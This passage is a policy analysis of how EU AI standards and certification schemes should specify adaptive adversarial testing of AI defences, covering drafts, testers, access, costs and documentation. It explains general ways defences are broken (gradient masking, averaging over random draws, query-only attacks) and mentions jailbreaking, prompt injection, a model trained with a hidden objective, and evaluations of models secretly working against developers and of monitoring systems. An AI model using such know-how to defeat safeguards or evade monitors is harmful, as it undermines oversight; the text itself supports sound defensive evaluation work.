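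The choice of test therefore has legal consequences. If a harmonised standard required only AutoAttack, a defence that masks its gradients could pass. Its provider would then benefit from the presumption of conformity, even if an expert could break the defence in a week. An authority could still act against the product, but it would first have to overcome the presumption.

The Commission's original 2023 request to the standards bodies asked for objectively verifiable criteria and workable methods of assessing compliance. The committee now works under a 2025 request, cited in CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. Objective criteria don't rule out an expert attack. Anyone can check whether an altered image stays within the limit and fools the classifier, and an auditor can check how many hours the experts worked. Verifying that they looked in the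 right places is much harder, so a standard that required a "thorough" adaptive attack without defining the term would probably not meet the request.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that no single robustness test could suit every system, because the tester has to know which aspect of performance must stay stable and what disturbances the system must withstand. Protection against deliberate attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may matter little to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. They propose a general standard for shared principles, more specific standards for each field, and an updatable repository of test methods. For attack testing, such a repository could hold the current fixed attacks, so that the committee wouldn't have to revise the whole standard whenever someone published a better one.

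### The European drafts

The most important draft is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), which supports Article 15(5). Its clause on adversarial testing covers identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and stating what the attacker knows. Separate clauses cover red-team testing and acceptance criteria.

The wording of those clauses is not freely available. The public sample of the draft stops partway through the definitions, so it contains no clause on adaptive or expert attacks. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft from €149.80, according to its catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). Earlier versions were even harder to obtain because the committee's projects are confidential until the public enquiry, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European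 Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

The sample's heading "Identification of relevant adversarial attacks" suggests that testers choose attacks to suit the product instead of running one list on everything. The testing clauses fill about four pages, and the acceptance criteria take up less than one, so the draft is unlikely to contain detailed pass marks for many kinds of system. The definitions, in roughly alphabetical order, go from "AI model" to "adversarial example" without defining an adaptive attack.

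The CEN-CENELEC draft also includes the principle that where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use an alternative if it justifies this in the technical documentation. This could weaken any demand for expert work, because a small provider might argue that it can't obtain a skilled attack team and that a fixed test should be enough. According to its scope, the draft contains "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate, but it offers no guarantee against every possible attack.

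The public enquiry on the draft ran from 15 May to 15 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets the committee skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next version. If the committee uses this procedure for prEN 18282, a request for an explicit rule on adaptive attacks could be deferred to a second edition. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

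Work on robustness in the Act's narrower sense is further behind. Part 2 of a project listed in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* originally covered both accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Part 2 covered transparency instead, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. DIN gives 4 August as the start date of a separate robustness project. The delay matters less for adversarial testing than it might seem, because the robustness part will presumably deal with errors and faults. The data sheet also lists prEN 18285, a framework for conformity assessment, as still in development.

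According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the Commission has cited one finished standard, EN 18286. That standard covers quality management under Article 17, so following it creates no presumption that a system can withstand attacks.

### Three instruments that already ask for adversarial testing

Article 55 of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many chatbots, when they pose "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods and conduct and document adversarial testing. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

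The code requires signatories to evaluate their models with scientific rigour, including reproducibility, and to give evaluation teams adequate time and resources. Signatories must also try to bring out a model's dangerous capabilities about as effectively as a realistic malicious user could. Safeguards must be sufficiently robust against adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, but the code doesn't name particular attacks. Signatories must include independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found nobody qualified.

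The code thus prescribes a process and a level of effort. It also partly prescribes an outcome, because the safeguards have to work. The signatory decides much of what counts as sufficient, so two evaluators could do equally careful work and reach different conclusions. The code's duties apply to the model, so a company that builds a recruitment tool on such a model still needs to test its own tool under Article 15.

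ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2026) covers a wider range of systems. ETSI is a European standards body for telecommunications and related technologies. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, developers must test security before release, and the organisations that operate the systems must test again before deployment. HackerOne reads the standard as requiring tests under adversarial conditions, including manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. The company sells such testing, which gives it a reason to read the requirement broadly.

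EN 304 223 grew out of a British government code of practice that makes testing compulsory but only recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. The code requires a testing process but includes very little about how much effort it should involve. ETSI's companion specification for assessing conformity can help assessors check that someone tested the system, but it can't supply a pass mark or a minimum effort that the main standard lacks. A developer who ran a fixed attack for an afternoon and one who hired experts for a month could both claim to have tested their systems.

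AIUC-1 is a private certification for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also offers insurance for agents. It requires a third party to test an agent's resistance to adversarial inputs, including prompt injection, every three months, following a taxonomy of threats. The certification prescribes the process and schedule, but the tester chooses the individual attacks. Regular testing is useful when attacks improve quickly, but four shallow tests a year could find less than one long test.

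| Instrument | Particular attack | Outcome | Effort | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | No | Partly: safeguards must be sufficiently robust | Yes, in general terms | Yes, normally with external evaluators |
| EN 304 223 | No | No pass mark | Very little | Yes, before release and before deployment |
| AIUC-1 | No, but a taxonomy of threats | Resistance to adversarial inputs | Mainly the frequency of tests | Yes, by a third party |

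### Four ways to write the requirement

A standard could specify the attacks, the attacker's strength, or the testers' hours and skills, or it could require a testing process along with a fixed minimum test. The sample clauses below and their 30% pass mark are invented. The random-resizing defence by Xie and colleagues is a good test case for them. Its accuracy was 32.8% under its developers' attack and 0.0% under the attack by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

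**A clause that names the attacks** might read:

> The laboratory shall run the attack programs in Annex A, with the versions and settings given there. The system conforms if it classifies at least 30% of the test images correctly.

Two assessors would nearly always agree unless a result was very close to 30%. If Annex A contained only the developers' attack, both would pass the random-resizing defence and overestimate how well it withstands attack.

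Lists of attacks are easy to compile. ETSI's *Security Testing of AI*, a technical report, names and describes more than a dozen, including Square Attack and FAB, which AutoAttack also uses, and groups them by how much the attacker knows. But if a committee adds new attacks, providers can still tune their defences to the longer list.

**A clause that names the attacker's strength** borrows the idea of attack potential from security certification:

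> No attack within the threat model that requires Moderate attack potential or less shall reduce accuracy below 30%.

This clause comes closest to what a buyer wants to know, but it is also the one assessors are most likely to disagree on. One assessor might estimate gradients over random resizing patterns, reach 0.0% and fail the product, while another might stop at 32.8% and pass it. Even if both found the stronger attack, they could disagree about whether it takes a Moderate or a High attacker.

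However carefully the assessors work, the provider also cannot be sure that its product meets the requirement, because if someone publishes an easy attack a year later, it will show that the product never met it.

**A clause that names the hours and skills** promises less:

> Two attackers, each with at least three successful attacks on published defences, shall spend 25 working days attacking the system. They shall have its weights, code and documentation, and 2,000 hours of GPU time. The system conforms if they find no attack within the threat model that reduces accuracy below 30%.

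As in any fixed-time evaluation, two assessors could reach different verdicts, but a pass would still accurately describe the testing done, even if another team later broke the product. However, a laboratory paid by the provider could spend the required time on unpromising attacks and still comply fully.

**A process with a fixed minimum test beneath it** combines parts of the other clauses:

> The laboratory shall run the attacks in Annex A and fail any system whose accuracy falls below 30%. It shall then identify each component that could interfere with an attack, test the system with that component removed or replaced, and use what it has learned to attack the complete system. Where a component is random, the attack shall average gradients over fresh random draws. This work shall last at least 15 working days. The system fails if any attack within the threat model reduces its accuracy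 below 30% and a second laboratory confirms the result.

Two competent assessors would probably agree on random resizing, because the clause tells both to average over the random patterns. The committee can turn lessons from broken defences into instructions like this one. Assessors would be less likely to agree on k-Winners-Take-All the first time anyone tested it, because the committee would have had no such lesson to write down.

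An invented calculation shows what the minimum test adds. Suppose it catches 60 of every 100 flawed products, every time. An expert team has a 70% chance of finding the flaw in any product, independently of other teams and of whether the minimum test catches it. The minimum test followed by one team catches

$$0.6+0.4\times0.7=0.88,$$

or 88% of flawed products. Two assessors can disagree only about the 40% that the minimum test misses, so they disagree on $0.4\times2\times0.7\times0.3$, or 16.8%.

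| Requirement | Flawed products caught | Two assessments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test only | 60% | 0% |
| One expert team only | 70% | 42% |
| Fixed test, then one expert team | 88% | 16.8% |
| Fixed test, then two expert teams, with any break counting as a fail | 96.4% | 6.6% |

The combination does better than experts alone on both measures, though the figures are probably too favourable, because flaws that a fixed test misses may also be harder for people to find. If a team had only a 40% chance of finding those flaws, the fixed test and one team would catch 76% of flawed products and disagree on 19.2%. That is still better on both measures than an expert team that finds 70% of flaws on its own.

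For most products, a process with a fixed minimum test looks like the best choice. A committee can write it in verifiable terms, and it doesn't let a known weakness through just because a team tested poorly. The contents list of prEN 18282 includes both adversarial and red-team testing, so it would allow such a structure. The committee may still change the clauses that determine whether the final standard contains a compulsory minimum and whether it requires attacks designed for the product.

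### Cost, small firms and legal certainty

Cost is a serious objection to requiring adaptive testing. At a hypothetical rate of €1,500 per attacker per day, two attackers working for 25 days would cost €75,000, excluding computing time and a second laboratory. A company that sells thousands of copies of a product could afford this, but a start-up with five customers might not. The provider would also have to pay again whenever it changed the defence enough to need a new attack.

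A standard can reduce costs by requiring expert work only where the provider's threat analysis shows that deliberate attacks matter. Tamponi and colleagues' epidemiologist wouldn't need the same test as a face-recognition company. The fixed minimum test should also come first, to avoid paying experts to attack a product that a free program can break. When many products use the same component, one team can attack it and share the results with later assessors, which saves more money.

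Internal control is also harder for small firms because they must find and judge the experts themselves. The Act requires notified bodies to consider smaller providers' needs when setting fees, but this doesn't reduce what a provider pays a consultant for its own assessment. Publicly funded laboratories or shared attack tools would help more. An automated search such as AutoDojo could also be a cheaper intermediate test, as long as the certificate doesn't describe it as an expert attack. A blanket exemption for small firms would be hard to defend, since a small company's recruitment software can still harm everyone who applies through it.

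The legal certainty objection is that a provider can't comply with a test it hasn't seen. Vague wording also creates uncertainty, which partly answers this objection. Tamponi and colleagues argue that overly generic standards leave providers too much to interpret and too much room for arbitrary choices. A provider told the threat model, the pass mark and the minimum effort knows more about what is required than one told only that its security must be "appropriate".

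A standard could also limit which attacks count, for instance to techniques published at least six months before the application. Providers would then know which techniques to prepare for. Assessors would probably lose little, since Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences without inventing a new technique. The test would remain adaptive because assessors would still have to choose and combine known techniques for the particular product. However, a product could pass even if the assessor had found a new way to break it, so the standard would need to require the provider to fix such a weakness by a set date.

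The provider's claim to certainty also weakens over time. Certificates from notified bodies can last up to four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products. An attack that requires a specialist when the certificate is issued may require only a free program before the certificate expires. If providers could rely on the original result for the whole period, the people the system affects would bear the risk of newly practical attacks. A fairer rule would keep the certificate in force when a new attack appears but require the provider to test the system against it promptly and act on the result.

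## Who carries out the attacks and how their competence is checked

The result of an expert attack depends heavily on who designs it, so a certification scheme has to decide who may do the work. The scheme could let a provider attack its own system, or give the job to a notified body, an accredited laboratory or a government institute. It could also open the system to the public through a competition or a bounty that pays outsiders for each weakness they report.

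| Tester | Skill | Access to the design | Independence | Cost | Who answers for a missed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own team | Knows the defence well, but may share its designers' blind spots | Complete | None | Staff time | The provider |
| Notified body | Strong in assessment, less certain in attack | Documents first, weights only as a last resort | Independent by law, but the provider pays | Provider's fee | The body, within the limits of national law |
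| Accredited laboratory | Checked for particular methods | Depends on the scheme or contract | Much like a notified body's | Provider's fee | Mainly a matter of contract |
| Government institute | Often high, but few staff | By agreement or legal power | No commercial tie, but open to political pressure | Public money | Usually nobody, as it issues no certificate |
| Competition or bounty | Very high at the top, low on average | Usually queries only | Good, if the provider doesn't control the results | Prizes and organisation | Nobody |

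### Five possible testers

A provider's engineers already know the code and can start at once, but they tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that developers' own tests can poorly predict how well outsiders' attacks will work.

The AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and to have staff who know the relevant kinds of AI system. It may subcontract an attack to specialists if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible for their work. It must carry liability insurance unless its member state takes on the liability. People harmed by a certified product may still find it hard to sue the notified body. In a 2017 case about faulty breast implants sold by the French company PIP, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that national law decides when patients can make such a claim.

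In March 2026 the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited the German testing company DEKRA to assess AI systems for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. DEKRA (2026) called itself the first certification body accredited for such systems under the AI Act, and Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* described it as "officially authorized". But accreditation only establishes competence. A member state must also designate the body and notify the Commission, which has to keep a public list of notified bodies, as the European Commission's *Article 35* explains. That list is the only reliable way to count designated bodies, and accreditation doesn't show that DEKRA is on it.

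An accredited laboratory usually does the testing, and a certification body decides whether to certify. Common Criteria laboratories are an example from outside AI, and their work is well documented, including their failure to find the EUCLEAK vulnerability. Accreditation covers only certain activities, so a laboratory accredited to measure a classifier's accuracy isn't necessarily competent to attack it.

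Government institutes can sometimes test a product without its developer's help. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, and found them easier to hijack than leading American models. Attackers tricked them into sending phishing emails, running malware and stealing login details. For closed models, an institute needs the developer's agreement or a legal power. The European Commission gained such a power over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

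A public competition such as Gray Swan's attracts people whom no laboratory employs. But participants choose their own targets, and nobody can require them to examine a particular component. Many suppliers would also refuse to show an unreleased product to hundreds of strangers. Competitions and bounties therefore look more useful as a check on certified products than as the main assessment. An accredited laboratory with a specialist attack team seems the best choice for the main assessment, provided someone has tested the team's skill.

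### How security certifiers check competence

Accreditation bodies assess the organisation. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors work for Germany's accreditation body, lists the applicable standards: ISO/IEC 17025 for testing, ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection, ISO/IEC 17065 for certifying products and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for auditing management systems. European Accreditation recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for notified bodies that assess systems under Annex VII of the AI Act, because it regards the review of technical documentation as product certification.

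For AI in other products, the recommended standard depends on the procedure in that product's own law. Jacobs and colleagues found that bodies accredited as management-system auditors can assess some machinery, boats and radio equipment. These auditors must also show that they know the product well enough to make professional judgements about it, but an auditor could meet that requirement for boats without knowing how to attack a neural network. According to a document on IPEX, an exchange platform for the EU's parliaments, the planned guidance on the AI Act covers the competence and designation of assessment bodies. That guidance could list attack skills explicitly.

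The EUCC, the European version of the Common Criteria, requires a laboratory to be accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 before it can evaluate any product. To work at the scheme's "high" assurance level, which covers AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5, the laboratory also needs authorisation from the national cybersecurity certification authority. The authority interviews the laboratory's staff and reviews at least one pilot evaluation to check whether they can test resistance to skilled attackers in the relevant technical field, such as smart cards.

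ISO/IEC 19896 covers the competence of individual testers and evaluators, which it divides into knowledge, skills, experience, education and effectiveness. Effectiveness roughly means the ability to use knowledge and skills productively. The standard has separate parts for cryptographic module testers and Common Criteria evaluators. A new part for people who attack AI systems could require them to recognise gradient masking, write a loss function for a whole defence and check an attack against its threat model.

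These requirements would keep out unqualified people, but they mostly concern attackers' knowledge and experience. A pilot evaluation comes closer to measuring performance, but it covers very few products. If the pilot contains one flaw, a team that finds only half of all flaws has an even chance of finding it.

### A proficiency test with planted flaws

Laboratories in other fields take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends each laboratory samples with known properties and compares the results. ISO/IEC 17025 already requires laboratories to compare their performance with that of others where suitable comparisons exist. For laboratories that attack AI models, the samples would be defended models with flaws known only to the organiser.

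The organiser could take a classifier, add a defence that masks its gradients, and keep an attack that breaks the defence. Each laboratory would receive the model, its code, a threat model and a fixed budget of time and computation. Laboratories would score a success only by submitting altered inputs, which a separate program would check against the permitted changes, so they would gain nothing by claiming flaws they had only guessed at.

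The score could also give credit for partial success. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy left by the standard automated procedure, $a_K$ the accuracy left by the organiser's attack, and $a_L$ the accuracy left by the laboratory's attack. The laboratory has closed

$$s=\frac{a_0-a_L}{a_0-a_K}$$

of the known gap. If the standard procedure leaves 60%, the organiser's attack 10% and the laboratory's 20%, then $s$ is 0.8. A score above 1 would mean that the laboratory had found a better attack than the organiser, who would then have to revise the reference value.

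One model would say little about a laboratory, for the same reason that one pilot evaluation does. Suppose that a test contains ten flawed models of equal difficulty, and that a laboratory passes if it breaks at least eight. A laboratory that breaks each one independently with probability $p$ passes with probability

$$\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}.$$

| Size of test | Chance of passing if $p=0.9$ | Chance of passing if $p=0.7$ |
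|---|---|---|
| 10 models, 8 needed | 93% | 38% |
| 30 models, 24 needed | 97% | 16% |

A test with thirty models distinguishes good laboratories from mediocre ones much better than a test with ten, but it would be very expensive. If two attackers each spend 15 days on every model, at a hypothetical €1,500 per person per day, ten models cost €450,000 and thirty cost €1.35 million. Shorter tasks would be cheaper, though they would favour teams that work quickly over teams that find difficult flaws. A scheme could spread the test over several years and count only models attacked by people who still work at the laboratory.

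Some of the models in the test should have no serious flaw, ideally with a mathematical proof that they have none. If a team knows every model is broken, it will keep looking until it finds something, whereas on an ordinary job it might have stopped after a week. It would be best to disguise the test as a normal commission from a supplier, so that the laboratory doesn't know it is being tested.

Choosing the flaws is harder, because an organiser can only plant flaws it understands. To test whether laboratories can find new ones, it could use flaws that independent researchers have found in real products but not yet published. Researchers often give a manufacturer time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and laboratories could attack the product during that period if the manufacturer agreed.

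Others have tried parts of a proficiency test for laboratories that attack AI defences. In TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence agencies, NIST measures how well teams' software distinguishes clean models from models with hidden backdoors. This tests detection software, not people who attack defences. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to the training data, did not. This exercise was closer to a proficiency test, but it used a single model, and the flaw was a hidden goal rather than a weak defence. It is unclear whether anyone has run a full test.

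### What the tester may see

The team with the least access failed, but this is weak evidence that access matters, because the teams also differed in other ways. Even so, if a scheme sets high standards for its testers but withholds the design from them, they will find less than they are capable of finding.

Providers have good reasons to be cautious about showing testers their designs. EU law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A provider can show a tester the design under a confidentiality agreement without losing that protection, and the AI Act also binds notified bodies to confidentiality. But testers will still remember what they learned if they later work for a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had this worry about outside evaluators. Measures under discussion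 included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Even unusually broad access can be incomplete. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company hardware and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams. The company still withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. An evaluator could study many risks without the architecture, but its absence would hinder an attacker more, because Tramèr and colleagues often succeeded by isolating or replacing one part of a defence.

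A provider could run the tester's program on its own servers and return only the gradients. This would allow PGD while keeping the weights secret, but the tester couldn't replace a component that masks the gradients. Letting the tester substitute parts of the model would solve this but reveal more of the design. For a language model protected by separate filters, disclosing the filters and keeping the model secret may be enough. Nasr and colleagues' search attacked MELON through queries, and details of MELON's design made it more successful.

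People who built a defence can also point out its weak spots. In November, OpenAI announced its own programme for outside assessors, including Apollo Research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

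Testers who can only send queries can still prove that a product is weak. If they find an attack that works, an attacker with more access can use it too, so the result is as valid as one from a white-box test. A failed attack supports a much narrower claim, for example that attackers who didn't know the defence failed to break a particular version of the product with a stated set of methods and 10,000 queries. That claim wouldn't cover an employee who leaks the design or an attacker who obtains the weights. For a hosted product whose design stays secret, it may still cover most of the attackers the product will face.

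The provider must also keep the product unchanged during the test. Otherwise it could fix weaknesses as the queries revealed them, or block the tester's account, and the final score would apply to a product that nobody had fully attacked.

### Audits and pledges in 2026

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the auditor must assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, and must have technical expertise in safety. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the law's section on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The audit therefore examines the developer's processes. If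 a framework promises attack tests, the auditor can check that the developer carried them out, but auditing compliance doesn't require attacking the model.

California enacted two laws on outside assessment. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations. Senator McNerney's office says these organisations will assess AI systems and models and must have appropriate expertise. Their assessments could include attack tests, depending on their methods. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. It does not regulate the tests themselves, and an honest, independent auditor may still lack skill in attacking AI systems. MLex (2026) calls the two laws a first step towards audit requirements.

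In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give embedded independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a commitment to outside auditors or evaluators.

Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, and its planned work includes adversarial testing. METR gained access on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has more limited access and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report, and this work is closer to an audit than an attack.

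On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo will check, among other claims, whether strong red teaming fails to bring out such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. It has also provisionally agreed to assess the systems that monitor models, after an earlier exercise that stress-tested them. That assessment is probably the closest of these projects to an adaptive attack on a defence. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

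Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. It may also run some of its own evaluations on the available models. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff involved, decides on requests for more access, and bars publication of results on models it uses only internally. Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

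Most of this work checks whether a model misbehaves by itself or whether a company manages its risks well. A model could pass both checks and still follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email, so none of the pledges would replace a requirement to attack the finished product.

### Too few experts, and who pays them

In October 2025, the association of notified bodies for medical devices warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the AI Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Skilled attackers are probably scarcer still, because assessors who can review documentation don't necessarily know how to break a defence. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the outside evaluators of frontier models as a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits. METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI and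 has investigated security incidents at both. If developers barred evaluators from working for two of them at once, each group could serve fewer developers.

A scheme can save expert time by running the fixed attacks first and by letting laboratories share experts, as long as they don't count the same attacker as two independent teams. Competitions could help with recruitment, since they show who can break a well-defended model, whatever their qualifications. Neither sharing experts nor holding competitions would produce many more experts quickly, so requiring expert attacks for every high-risk system might create long queues or encourage superficial work.

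Payment creates a different problem, because a laboratory that depends on repeat business has a reason to look less hard for flaws. If it finds none, nobody can easily tell whether that is because the product was strong. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that frontier developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group when Anthropic chose Faculty, and Anthropic pays for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The arrangement appears to conflict with the letter's condition on other business, regardless of the quality of Faculty's work.

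Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. This removes one source of pressure, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's goodwill to get more access and to carry out the larger assessment planned for 2027. For certification, the provider could pay a fee to the scheme, which would choose and pay the laboratory. A laboratory that broke a product would not lose future work with that provider, because the provider would have no say in which laboratory was chosen next.

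Some forms of payment could make attackers try harder. The AI Evaluator Forum rejects any payment that depends on an evaluator's findings, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the Illinois bill became law, describes the same rule in the bill for auditors. That rule makes sense when a finding is an opinion that money could influence. But a second laboratory can check a working attack, so a bonus for each confirmed break would be hard to earn dishonestly. It could still tempt a team to collect easy breaks and neglect a difficult but more serious flaw. A scheme could reduce that temptation by paying the bonus only once per product, from its own funds, on top of a fee that covers the full search whatever the team finds.

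## How the thoroughness of an attack is documented

When experts fail to break a product, a certification body has no altered inputs to check, so it has to judge the search itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a claim of robustness to a theorem, and the attack test behind it to a proof. A mathematician can reject a proof because one step is wrong, without showing that the theorem is false. Critics of a defence have usually had to break it before anyone would reject its evaluation, which takes much more work than pointing out a mistake in the test. A certifier needs a record detailed enough for a reviewer to find such a mistake without breaking the product.

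### What a reviewer needs to see

Tramèr and colleagues suspect that developers kept reusing old adaptive attacks unchanged partly because earlier papers showed only the final, successful attack. In their own write-ups, they explain how each defence works, give their first hypotheses about its weaknesses, describe the experiments that followed, and then present the final attack and its lessons. They describe the work in the order they did it, without tidying up the account afterwards.

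A certifier needs a detailed record of the attacks tried even more when none of them succeeded. Suppose an expert suspects that a rounding step is hiding the gradient. A useful entry might read, "Replaced rounding with a smooth function, 500 steps, accuracy fell from 61% to 60%, so rounding is probably not what protects the model." A reviewer could disagree with that conclusion or notice that the expert tried only one smooth function, which would be impossible if the entry read only "adaptive attacks failed".

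| Part of the record | Question a reviewer can answer with it |
|---|---|
| Threat model and pass mark | Were the attackers looking for the right thing? |
| Access to weights, code and documents | Could a better-informed attacker do more? |
| Hypotheses | Which parts of the defence did nobody examine? |
| Every attack, including the failures | Did the attackers try several ideas, or one idea many times? |
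| Software versions, settings and the reasons for them | Could another laboratory run the same attack? |
| Computation and queries | Did an attack fail only because its budget ran out? |
| Expert hours for each activity | How much of the time went into attacking? |
| Reason for stopping | Had the attackers run out of ideas, or only of time? |

An attack's name alone doesn't show how thorough the attack was, because Cinà and colleagues found that the same attack could be far weaker in one software library than in another. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to report all settings and how they chose them, partly because this shows how far they adapted the attack to the defence. They also recommend a shorter table of varied, carefully tuned attacks over a huge table of similar ones. A certifier still needs the full list of attacks, but ten versions of PGD shouldn't count as ten separate pieces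 of evidence.

Security certifiers already have a reporting format that an AI certification scheme could adapt. Under the Common Criteria methodology (2022), evaluators write an evaluation technical report that identifies the exact product, its developer and the evaluator. They describe the product's main components and list their methods, tools, constraints and assumptions. For each part of the evaluation, they give a verdict and explain what they did and how they reached it. They also list every document they relied on, with its issuer, title and version.

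The report goes to the evaluation authority, which uses it to confirm that the evaluators worked to the required standard. Under the Common Criteria, each scheme can ask for more information if the authority needs it. The general minimum content for the report doesn't include the hours spent, the computation used or the ideas abandoned, so a scheme for neural networks should require them. It should also use the current texts, since the framework's catalogue of assurance requirements has a new edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

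Evaluators can also write a separate observation report when they find a problem or need a clarification, and they must write one if the product fails. The report describes the problem and its severity, names the organisation that should resolve it, recommends a timetable and explains what will happen if the problem isn't resolved. For AI products, the report would be a good place to record a weakness that experts suspected but couldn't exploit. If they thought a detector was masking its gradients but had only two days left to test it, the authority could use the report to decide whether to pay for more work.

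### Quick checks for a weak attack

A reviewer can spot some weak attacks from a few extra experiments, several of which follow from the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. For example, an attacker who can change pixels without limit can turn a photograph of a truck into one of a frog, so accuracy should fall to zero. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting accuracy against the size of the permitted change and extending the plot until accuracy reaches zero.

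Doubling the number of steps in an attack should make no noticeable difference to the result. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8 on pixel changes, white-box attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, but at least one case took a million. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a developer can't reasonably make a low number of steps part of the threat model. This check can mislead if the gradient is zero, because the attack will make no more progress in 2,000 steps than in 1,000. Removing the limit on pixel changes would expose that problem.

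White-box attacks should succeed at least as often as query-only ones, and Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing them image by image. If each attack leaves 60% accuracy but they succeed on different images, the white-box attack is missing adversarial examples that the query-only attack found, even though the averages match. The comparison is less useful for randomised defences, because query-only attacks also tend to do badly against them.

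Other checks depend on the defence. Evaluators can fix a randomised defence to a single random draw, which should make it easy to attack. They can remove the defence and confirm that the attack works on the undefended model. If they have written a new attack program, they can test it on a model known to be weak.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some useless defences to pass every check, while some of the strongest defences of the time, including the adversarial training behind the CIFAR-10 challenge network, didn't pass them all. A certifier should therefore require an explanation for each failed check rather than reject the evaluation automatically.

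### Indicators of attack failure

A program can do some of this checking. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) identifies six ways gradient attacks go wrong and introduces a measurement for each.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Approximate the gradient of the faulty component |
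| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average over random draws |
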